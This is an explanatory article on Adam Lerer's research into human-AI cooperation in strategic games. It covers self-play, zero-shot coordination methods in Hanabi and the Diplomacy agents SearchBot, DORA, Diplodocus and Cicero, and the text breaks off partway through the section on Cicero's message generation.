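# Adam Lerer on Cicero and human-AI cooperation in strategic games

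## Who is Adam Lerer, and why is cooperating with people harder than beating them?

Adam Lerer is an artificial intelligence researcher who has worked mainly on programs that play strategic games, particularly ones that have to cooperate with people. He was a corresponding author of the 2022 *Science* paper on Cicero, a program that negotiates in ordinary language and plays the board game Diplomacy at a human level. Cicero came after about five years of work on the more basic problem of how a program that has practiced only with copies of itself can cooperate with a partner it has never played with.

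dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists papers by Lerer from 2009 onward, the earliest of them on open-source tools for collecting data in developing countries. On his papers from 2017 to 2021 he appears as a member of Facebook AI Research, the laboratory that later became Meta FAIR. Some of his work has little to do with games. With Sam Gross and Rob Fergus he trained neural networks to predict whether a stack of blocks would topple (2016). *Composable Planning with Attributes* (2018), with Amy Zhang and others, describes an agent that plans toward new goals by way of attributes that a user has named in advance. He was first author of the paper on PyTorch-BigGraph, a system for turning very large graphs into vectors, and one of 21 authors of the 2019 paper on PyTorch, the open-source library in which much of the field writes its neural networks. The research on cooperation is joint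 work throughout, at first with Alexander Peysakhovich and later with Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster and Noam Brown, so the results below belong to those teams and not to Lerer alone.

### Why self-play is enough for beating people

A game-playing program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Self-play trains an agent by having it play against or with copies of itself. The method is appealing largely because it needs no records of human games and no human opponents.

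Self-play also has a strong justification in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) give the argument in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. If self-play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. A game can have many equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium policy is also a minimax policy, which secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. So it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds or how the opponent learned the game. An opponent with strange habits can do no better than the equilibrium result, and will often do worse.

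Lerer worked on two methods of this kind. Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization (2019), with Brown, Gross and Tuomas Sandholm, has a program play against itself, estimate how much better each alternative action would have done (its "regret"), and shift probability toward the actions with the most regret. It replaces the enormous tables that earlier versions needed with neural networks. ReBeL (2020), with Brown, Anton Bakhtin and Qucheng Gong, combines self-play with search during the game, extending an approach used by chess and Go programs to games with hidden information, such as poker.

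The guarantee no longer holds once the players share a goal. Cooperative games often have several equilibria that are equally good but incompatible. Each is a convention that helps only if the partners share it. Lerer and Peysakhovich gave the example of self-driving cars that train together in simulation. The cars may learn not to hit each other but still drive on the wrong side of the road for the country they later enter, a mistake that would not show up in their training score.

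### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrated the difficulty with a toy example in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without talking to the other. If they pull the same lever they earn 1 point, and otherwise they earn nothing. Because the levers are identical, they can only guess, and they average 0.1 points. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1.

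A self-play agent controls both players during training. It soon learns that matching on a full-value lever scores 1, settles on one of the nine, and scores perfectly with itself. An agent from a separate training run does the same, but its random starting point may lead it to a different lever. When the two agents meet, they match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one both agents can single out from the game's description, because the other nine are interchangeable, and two agents that choose it score 0.9 every time. Ordinary self-play would never choose this lever, because self-play maximizes an agent's score with itself and matching on any of the other nine scores higher. When Hu and colleagues trained agents on the game with 30 different random seeds, the self-play agents scored 1.0 in training and, as expected, failed with agents from other runs.

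Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner one has never trained or played with. The lever game is a deliberately simplified version of this task. Real people might all choose the leftmost lever, using its position as the sort of shared cue that the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Hu and colleagues assumed that the players have no such cues and can use only the structure of the game.

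### Partners with a reason to cheat

Lerer's first papers on cooperation, three years before the lever game, addressed a different obstacle, the social dilemma, in which each player can gain by acting selfishly but the other loses more than that player gains. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. When people play it repeatedly, a good strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It rewards cooperation, resists exploitation, and returns to cooperation once the partner does. But to use it, a player must be able to tell which move counts as cooperation, and in a video game cooperation is a long sequence of small actions rather than a single move.

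*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) proposed a version for such games called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It begins with two rounds of self-play, one that produces a selfish policy by giving each copy of the agent only its own reward, and one that produces a cooperative policy by giving each copy the sum of both players' rewards.

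During the real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and checks every move its partner makes. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the partner can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, if both players cooperate from then on. The partner's gain from a suspicious move *a* is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *c*), where *c* is the move the cooperative policy would have chosen. The agent estimates this gain by simulating a batch of games from the actual move and another batch from *c*, then taking the difference in the partner's average reward. It keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to its selfish policy for *k* turns, with *k* large enough that the partner loses somewhat more than it gained, since a punishment that exactly canceled the gain would leave the partner indifferent between defecting and cooperating. Then the agent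 resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating.

One of the test games was Coins, in which two players move around a small grid picking up colored coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Selfish self-play produced agents that grabbed everything and averaged 2 points each. Pairs of unconditional cooperators averaged 68, and pairs of tit-for-tat agents averaged 63. But a partner scored 41 points more by cheating an unconditional cooperator than by cooperating with it, whereas a partner facing the tit-for-tat agent scored 33 points more by cooperating. Tit-for-tat only partly protected an agent from a selfish player. It earned 16 points less than a selfish agent would have in the same position, while the unconditional cooperator earned 58 less.

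It mattered that the agent measured defection by its value instead of just looking for unexpected moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a "grim" agent that turned selfish permanently if its partner didn't take the expected cooperative action. Two copies of it averaged 2 points in Coins, no better than outright defectors, because separately trained cooperators differ in harmless ways and the grim agent treated every difference as defection.

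The simulations take a lot of computation, and the agent has to see what its partner is doing. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) tried judging the partner by results alone. Their agent tracks its own total reward and cooperates as long as the total stays above a threshold between what it would have earned with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one. In a version of the video game Pong where each point scored takes 2 points from the opponent, this rule did about as well as tit-for-tat. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the penalty to a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points. The average penalty was the same, but now a defector could go unpunished for a long time by luck. In games of 1,000 steps, a partner did 5.7 points better by cheating the outcome-based agent than by cooperating with it, but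 did 2.5 points better by cooperating with the forward-looking tit-for-tat agent than by cheating it.

A third paper from the same year dealt with cooperation that fails more from fear than from greed. In a Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone does badly, so both tend to choose a safe, mediocre alternative. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied the effect of making an agent prosocial by rewarding it for its partner's reward as well as its own. Suppose the payoffs are 2 for hunting together, 1 for playing safe and −2 for hunting alone. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is more than 75 percent likely to hunt. For an agent that weighs both players' rewards equally, the threshold is 37.5 percent. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player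 games of this type, making even one agent prosocial enough steers the pair toward the better outcome, which can benefit that agent too. Results were mixed in larger groups. In a five-player game where the least diligent member determined everyone's reward, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial. Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit in true social dilemmas.

### Learning the local custom

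The tit-for-tat papers assumed that any way of cooperating is compatible with any other, which is not true in the lever game. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledged this assumption in 2017 and wrote that if it fails, the agents face a coordination problem as well as the temptation to cheat. They set the coordination problem aside until the next year, when they returned to it with observationally augmented self-play.

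The idea is to show the agent a small sample of how the group it will join behaves, as pairs of situations and actions. Training then combines self-play, in which the agent learns to earn reward, with behavioral cloning, in which it learns to predict the recorded actions. The sample is usually far too small to teach the agent the game, but self-play does that. The sample only has to guide training toward the right equilibrium out of the few that exist.

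In the main demonstration, ten agents drove around a grid toward changing goals, with a penalty of 5 for hitting one another. Across 20 training runs, some groups settled on driving on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. Self-play combined with twenty observations, two for each driver, was enough to teach a newcomer the correct side, but behavioral cloning on the same observations did not produce a competent driver. In a second test, a speaker used 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, a setup that allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages. A modest sample plus self-play succeeded again, while cloning the listener failed badly.

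The groups in these tests were other trained agents, not people. The method also depends on the group already playing some equilibrium. Human drivers come close to that when they choose a side of the road, but it is much less clear whether human players of a complicated game do.

### Hanabi

Most of the later work used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each color from 1 to 5, and each correctly placed card earns a point, for a maximum of 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one color or one rank. The team regains a hint token by discarding a card or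 completing a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card, and losing all three ends the game, normally with a score of zero.

Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so good players make each hint convey more than its literal meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, distinguished playing with partners who have agreed on a system from playing with unknown partners after at most a few games together. Self-play excels at the first, partly by developing private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a typical example, in which a hint of "blue" means "play your first card from the left." Researchers still use the game to study cooperation between strangers, now including language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harsher variant with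 one life and three hints.

Other-Play, the method from the lever paper, uses a game's symmetries to discourage private codes. A symmetry is a relabeling that leaves the game essentially unchanged, such as swapping all the blue and red cards in Hanabi. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies that scores best together, while Other-Play looks for the policy that scores best on average when the partner follows the same policy under a random relabeling. In every training game, the colors are shuffled independently for each of the two agents. If one agent tries to use "blue" to mean "play your first card," its partner may see green, and the code doesn't improve their score. The conventions that survive training don't depend on which color is which. In the lever game, the same procedure shuffles the nine equal levers and leaves only the 0.9 lever fixed.

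Hu and colleagues measured success by cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play each other. Plain self-play agents scored 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding an extra training task, predicting whether a card is playable or safe to discard, raised it to 22.07. The extra task accounts for much of the improvement, since agents trained with it but without Other-Play scored 17.65.

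They also tested the agents with people, which was rare in this line of research. Twenty members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, each played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The scoring let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, which happened in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. When games on the same deck were compared, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 cases and tied in two. The players all came from one small club, and Hu and colleagues called the numbers preliminary. A hand-written program by another group had earlier averaged around 15 with human partners, so the result was stronger evidence that self-play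 could be repaired than that it improved on careful design by hand.

Other-Play has two weaknesses, which its creators partly acknowledged. Someone must supply the symmetries, and some arbitrary codes involve no symmetry at all. One of their own agents had learned to use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card," which works however the colors are shuffled. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, later removed the need to know the symmetries by using a series of agents, each trained to respond to the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this in 2020 without success. Training all the levels at the same time seems to have made the difference.

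Lerer also worked on search in Hanabi. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, introduced SPARTA, which starts from a policy known to all players. It simulates how each possible move would turn out across the hands the player might be holding, and departs from the agreed move only for a clear improvement. This raised the best self-play score from 24.08 to 24.61. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the exact calculation of possible hands with a neural network's estimate. This kept 55 percent of the benefit when computation was cut by a factor of 35.8, and 91 percent when it was cut by a factor of 4.6. Both methods assume that the partner's policy is known, so on their own they don't help an agent play with strangers.

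The learned estimate of hidden cards became a component of Off-Belief Learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) presented in *Off-Belief Learning* as a more thorough way to prevent private codes. Suppose a partner points out a green card. The card is certainly green, but the inference that it is also playable is valid only if the partners share a convention of hinting playable cards. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to infer its hidden cards as though all earlier moves had come from a player acting at random. A random player's hint is still true, so the agent can conclude that the card is green, but it can infer nothing from the choice of that hint over another. The agent also assumes that from now on everyone will play well, using the same policy it is learning. It therefore still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act on the facts.

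A small game shows why both halves are needed. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself, or quit for 1 point. Agents trained through self-play used the bulb, but about half took "on" to mean dog and half took it to mean cat, so agents that had not trained together scored either +10 or −10. Agents trained only to respond to a random partner quit, because information doesn't help a partner who guesses blindly. Off-Belief agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner.

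Hu and colleagues proved that the method has exactly one solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. They could also repeat the procedure with the finished agent in place of the random player. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves were sensible and factual, and higher levels add more steps of inference. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with a bot that Hu and colleagues trained by behavioral cloning on records from an online game site.

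| Training method | With itself | With agents from separate runs | With the bot cloned from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had a different network design, so their row is only a rough comparison. The level-1 agent uses no conventions, yet it scores almost 21 points out of 25. By level 4, the agent plays about as well with itself as the Other-Play agent does, and it scores nearly twice as much as that agent when paired with the human-like bot.

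That bot is only a stand-in for human players, however. Hu and colleagues did not test Off-Belief Learning with people, and wrote only that it would probably do much better with them than Other-Play. Their proof that the method has a single solution also covers only games in which players take turns. In a one-step game where players choose simultaneously, such as the lever game, the method is the same as ordinary self-play unless the designer first imposes an order on the moves. Hu and colleagues also noted that human players do things their agent cannot, such as discarding in deliberately predictable ways and working out new conventions with a partner mid-game. The agent did not learn from records of human play, which were used only to train the test partner. Most research on human partners in Hanabi avoided such data, according to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized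 Search* (2021), partly because little of it was publicly available.

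## How can an agent plan well and still play in a way people understand?

In Diplomacy, by contrast, Lerer and his colleagues relied on records of human games from the start, so they had to decide how far a program should depart from human play in search of better moves.

### Diplomacy without talking

Diplomacy has seven players and a map of Europe divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and one unit for each. A player wins by controlling 18 centers. On every turn, the players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, convoy an army across water, or support another unit.

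In Diplomacy, all units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot push a defender out of a province. It needs support from a neighboring unit, which may belong to any player. The support order must name the exact move, so if France supports an attack on one province and its ally attacks another, the support does nothing. Only one player can win outright, but getting far without allies is very hard.

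Many games end in a draw. A common scoring rule then gives each player the square of their number of centers, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would score about 66, 23 and 11 percent. An average player scores one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

In no-press Diplomacy the players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. The scores always add up to the same total, which makes the game zero-sum, but the guarantee for self-play covers only zero-sum games with two players. Diplomacy has seven, so two can gain together at the expense of a third.

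In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a policy by behavioral cloning on 46,148 online games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. They also trained a value function on human games. Their agent, SearchBot, improves on the cloned policy by searching one turn ahead. The cloned policy proposes a short list of likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders for that player's units. SearchBot then simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times, each time shifting probability toward the actions with the most regret. To judge an outcome, it lets the cloned policy play on for two or three more rounds of movement and applies the value function to the result. The simulations produce an approximate equilibrium, and SearchBot plays its own part of it.

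SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net, scored 26.6 percent, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Its search method was not guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium in a seven-player game. Gray and colleagues argued that human data suits this kind of search because it gives realistic estimates of what the other players will do.

### Learning Diplomacy from scratch

A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions on a turn, and SearchBot used human games to narrow them down. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which Lerer co-wrote, describes DORA, an agent trained without human games. DORA starts with random neural networks and learns by self-play. On each turn it computes an approximate equilibrium over a small set of candidate actions, then trains its networks to predict the equilibrium's policy and value. To find new candidates, it takes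 a good action, tries random changes to the orders of a few neighboring units, and keeps the change that does best against the current equilibrium.

They first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, where the self-play guarantee does apply. Top players of this version could practice against DORA as much as they liked before the 26 games that counted. DORA scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. It was superhuman, but a program trained specifically to exploit it won about nine games in ten.

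In the seven-player game, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another. The opponents were all bots, some of them trained on human games. DipNet in the table is an older bot trained by behavioral cloning. The "human-started" agent used the same kind of reinforcement learning as DORA, but began with networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate actions from them during training.

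| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot was nearly wiped out when it played against six copies of DORA, so DORA is not simply a weak player. It seems to play well within its own equilibrium, which outsiders cannot join, and a second DORA run found a different one. Support orders help explain this, because two allies attacking a third player need a shared convention for which unit attacks, which one supports, and where.

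DORA played against humans a year later, in the tournament described below. Over 50 games, each against six humans, it scored 13 percent and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. That score is close to average, so DORA could compete with humans, but the method that had beaten top players one on one gave it no advantage over a mixed group of opponents in the seven-player game.

### The price of leaving human play

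Behavioral cloning has the opposite weakness. A cloned policy follows the conventions of the people it copies but tends to play worse than they do, especially when they plan ahead. Search makes it stronger but may also make its play less human-like. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Athul Paul Jacob, Lerer and others introduced piKL, a search method that penalizes the agent for departing from human play. Lerer helped formulate the algorithm, test it and direct the project.

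Let *τ*(*a*) be the probability that the anchor policy, cloned from human games, gives to action *a*, and let *Q*(*a*) be that action's expected value. The agent looks for the policy *π* that maximizes

Σ *π*(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) log[*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)].

The first sum is the policy's expected value. The second is the KL divergence from the anchor, which is zero if the two policies are identical and becomes large if the agent favors actions that people rarely take. Lambda sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

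Suppose for now that the other players' policies are fixed. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another no longer helps. This happens when *Q*(*a*) − *λ* log[*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)] is the same for every action the agent might take. Solving for *π* gives

*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where the symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

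For example, say the anchor gives a probability of 0.9 to a move worth 0.5 and 0.1 to a move worth 0.6, because the people in the records usually chose the slightly worse move. At λ = 1, the better move's advantage of 0.1 multiplies its relative weight by only 1.1, and the agent still picks the usual move about 89 percent of the time. At λ = 0.1, the factor is 2.7, and the agent picks the usual move 77 percent of the time. At λ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and the agent picks the usual move less than 0.1 percent of the time. An action that the anchor never takes has a probability of zero at any λ, however valuable it is.

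In a real game the other players are choosing too, so the value of an action depends on their policies. piKL handles this by iteration. It starts with a list of likely actions for each player, and in every round it samples one action per player from their current policies. For each action on a player's list, it then calculates what that action would have earned against the others' sampled actions, and updates the action's average over all rounds so far. The next policy is

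*π*(*a*) ∝ exp{[*Q*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*)] / (*κ* + *λ*)},

where *Q*(*a*) is now that running average. The temperature *κ* keeps early policies from reacting too strongly to a few samples. As it shrinks toward zero, the rule becomes the earlier formula.

The agent's final policy is the average of its policies from all the rounds. Jacob and his co-authors proved that, with a suitable learning rate, the divergence of this average from the anchor is eventually no larger than a constant divided by λ. They also proved that in two-player zero-sum games the average approximates a Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as λ shrinks. Neither result guarantees that the agent will score well against six people.

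The researchers tested whether piKL resembled human play by having it predict the orders in 226 human games of no-press Diplomacy. They measured its strength in 700 games against six copies of the anchor policy. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the anchor and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it was less accurate than the anchor but beat ordinary equilibrium search by about 5 percent on score and 6 percent on accuracy. A little pressure toward human play made the agent both stronger and more predictable. DORA's most likely order matched the human one only 29.1 percent of the time.

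piKL was only slightly stronger than ordinary search. In games with a random mix of eight bots, piKL averaged 32.9 percent and the best unregularized search bot averaged 31.3 percent. The results were somewhat different in chess and Go, where the right amount of search made predictions slightly more accurate than cloning alone. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. This may be because strong players look ahead themselves, so a model that uses search describes their play better.

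### Diplodocus

In piKL, a single λ describes how closely the other players follow human habits and also sets how closely the agent follows them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) separated these two roles in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Lerer was one of six equal first authors and worked mainly on the paper's algorithm, the infrastructure and the project's direction.

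The version of piKL called DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda") draws a new λ for each player in every round of the search. In play, λ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the simulated opponents ranged from players who chose moves mostly for value to players who acted mostly out of habit. After the search, the agent chose its own move with λ = 0.0001, so it expected human-like play from the others while playing mostly for value itself. On the first turn, it used higher values, including 0.01 for its own move, to get the variety of openings that people play.

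They also put DiL-piKL inside DORA's self-play training, keeping the human anchor fixed. The value function then learned what a position is worth when strong but human-like players continue from it. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, which differed in the lowest λ used in training.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The participants knew that one player was a program but not which one. Besides Diplodocus and DORA, the agents included BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against the cloned policy.

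| Player | Rank among the 43 with at least five games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents. The standard errors were about 4 points for the two Diplodocus agents and BRBot, and 3 for DORA, so Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the results do not prove Diplodocus better than the best humans or clearly separate it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer, at more than two and a half standard errors. BRBot also learned from human games, so the tournament is stronger evidence for using human data than for Diplodocus's particular way of using it. Games among bots provide better evidence for the method. In those games, the two Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29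 percent, and BRBot scored 18 percent.

Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all three named one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Diplodocus could cooperate only through its moves. Cicero also used piKL, but its plans had to fit its conversations with other players.

### Hanabi with human data

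Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the same idea back to Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. Their three-step method, piKL3, starts with a policy trained to imitate the play in about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena.

1. Model people of different abilities. The program generates 250,000 new games using piKL with a range of λ values and trains a new model to imitate them. Lower values give stronger players who still follow human conventions.
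2. Train a partner for that model by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for departing from the cloned policy. The penalty discourages the agent from exploiting quirks of the model that real people don't share.
3. Search during the game, staying close to the policy from step 2 unless another move looks much better. This is meant to catch serious mistakes in situations that never came up in training.

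The comparison agent, BR-BC, was trained to score as high as possible when playing with the cloned policy, with no penalty and no search. In the first experiment, 56 people of varied ability each played one game with a human expert, one with BR-BC and one with piKL3, in random order and without knowing who their partner was. They averaged 14.54 points with the experts, 16.73 with BR-BC and 17.18 with piKL3.

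The difference between the two agents was far too small to be meaningful, and even the lead over the human experts is only suggestive, given standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The experts did badly mainly with weaker partners. The 17 beginners averaged 9.12 points with an expert and 14.47 with piKL3, but the 14 testers who called themselves experts did better with a human expert (23.14) than with piKL3 (19.29). Hu and colleagues noted that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions and can recognize them quickly. Most of the training games probably came from other kinds of players.

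In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. With piKL3, they averaged 22.23 points and got a perfect score in 32 percent of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23 percent with BR-BC. Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.097 and 0.058). Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three steps separately, so it isn't known which of them helped. They said the method's main limitation is that it needs large amounts of human data.

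### How much human data is enough?

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested that limitation. They built stand-ins for human Hanabi players by cloning the play in more than 100,000 games and then improving the clones through self-play with a KL penalty. When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player stand-ins scored 3 to 4 points more than the clones did, and they were only 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves. Other researchers can test their agents with the stand-ins online, but get only 3,079 human games for training, 1,858 of them two-player games.

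With so little data, the human-regularized method did poorly, averaging 12.76 points with the two-player stand-ins, compared with 10.16 for plain self-play and 2.12 for cloning alone. An agent trained to respond to the weak clone did better, at 19.41. Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data, came first with 21.04. The stand-ins, trained by the same general method on the full collection, average 22.76 with their own copies. The penalty for departing from the clone is useful only if the clone is good, and a couple of thousand games did not produce a good one. All these scores come from games with simulated people, and Dizdarević and colleagues left games with real people to future work.

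They also tried the language model DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt described the human players' conventions. Newer models can still mishandle conventions that people share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a small one-life Hanabi game in which Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed to two 1s, a playable red 1 and a useless duplicate. GPT 5.2 followed a common human rule that every hinted card will eventually be playable, and decided to play the older card, which was the duplicate.

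Results in driving were much more encouraging. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers on about 60 years of self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from a policy cloned from a small sample of human driving. They then placed each driver among recorded human traffic. Without human data, drivers caused a collision in 2.1 percent of test scenarios. Thirty minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7 percent, and three hours to 0.6 percent. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 percent. However, the drivers trained with 30 minutes of data left the road slightly more often than the pure self-play drivers, in 1.4 percent of scenarios instead of 0.6. The recorded cars couldn't react to the new driver, so this was a limited test of cooperation.

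The contrast with Hanabi probably arises because the basic customs of driving, such as keeping to a lane and leaving a gap, appear in almost any few minutes of traffic. Some Hanabi conventions rarely come up. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures Hanabi conventions by comparing how often played cards fail with how often they would be expected to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Human pairs on a site whose players teach one another conventions failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. For Off-Belief agents, this difference rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

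Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, traced most of the remaining difference to hints about one card that are meant to get the partner to play another. Such plays made up only about 4 percent of human plays, and none of the Off-Belief agents had learned to use these hints as people do. The level-5 agents still averaged 24.16 points with copies of themselves, compared with 18.52 in the human games, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent has learned how people communicate.

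## How does Cicero negotiate, and how well did it play?

Players of full-press Diplomacy negotiate privately in ordinary language before every turn, whereas Hanabi players have only hints. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues split Cicero into a planning module that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages to fit them. A language model trained only to imitate human messages could not have improved on them, and it would also have had to learn which moves are legal and which are good.

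### France and England try to end a fight

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and is fighting England, though both would do better if they stopped. Cicero offers to call off the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy, then chooses its next moves based on England's reply.

Suppose England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now puts the probability that England will leave at 85 percent, so it withdraws the fleet and begins moving its armies away from the coast. If England instead says it can't trust France after fighting it all game, Cicero puts the probability of an attack at about 90 percent, so it keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. England might also demand more, offering to leave the Channel only if France moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. Moving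 them would leave France too exposed, so Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

The conversation affects these plans through the anchor policy. For each of the other six players, a model trained on human games predicts that player's moves and Cicero's own from the board, the recent moves and the messages the two have exchanged. A piKL search uses these predictions as anchors and balances human habits against expected score. If England promises to leave the Channel, that move becomes more likely in the anchor, but the search lowers its probability again if England would gain a lot by breaking the promise. Cicero has no separate system for detecting lies in other players' messages.

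Cicero makes these predictions one player at a time because the negotiations are private. If it is planning an attack with an ally, it should not predict the victim's moves as if the victim had read their messages. But separate predictions miss the agreements that other players make among themselves. To account for these, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and gives more weight to those whose moves fit together, such as one player's attack and another's support for it. It then picks the move with the best expected score against the weighted combinations, with only a slight preference for moves that are likely under the anchor (λ = 0.003). Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses higher values of λ to predict the other players, so it expects them to follow the conversation more closely than it does.

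The expected scores come from a value function trained by self-play with a human anchor, as Diplodocus's was. Simulating conversations during this training would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so the practice games had no messages. The anchor was a single model of all seven players' moves together. It captures some of the effects of negotiation because human allies in the recorded games coordinated their moves.

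Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. Another model decides whether to write to each player. Imitating the average player would have made Cicero too quiet, since the top 5 percent of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes extra rules that made Cicero write more. For example, in the first two game years it tried to message everyone at the start of each turn.

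### Turning moves into messages

Cicero links planning to language by conditioning each message on an intent, which is a set of planned moves for the speaker and the listener. Records of human games contain messages and moves but no intents, so the team had to infer them. The players' actual moves would have been poor labels because some players lie and others change their plans after later messages.

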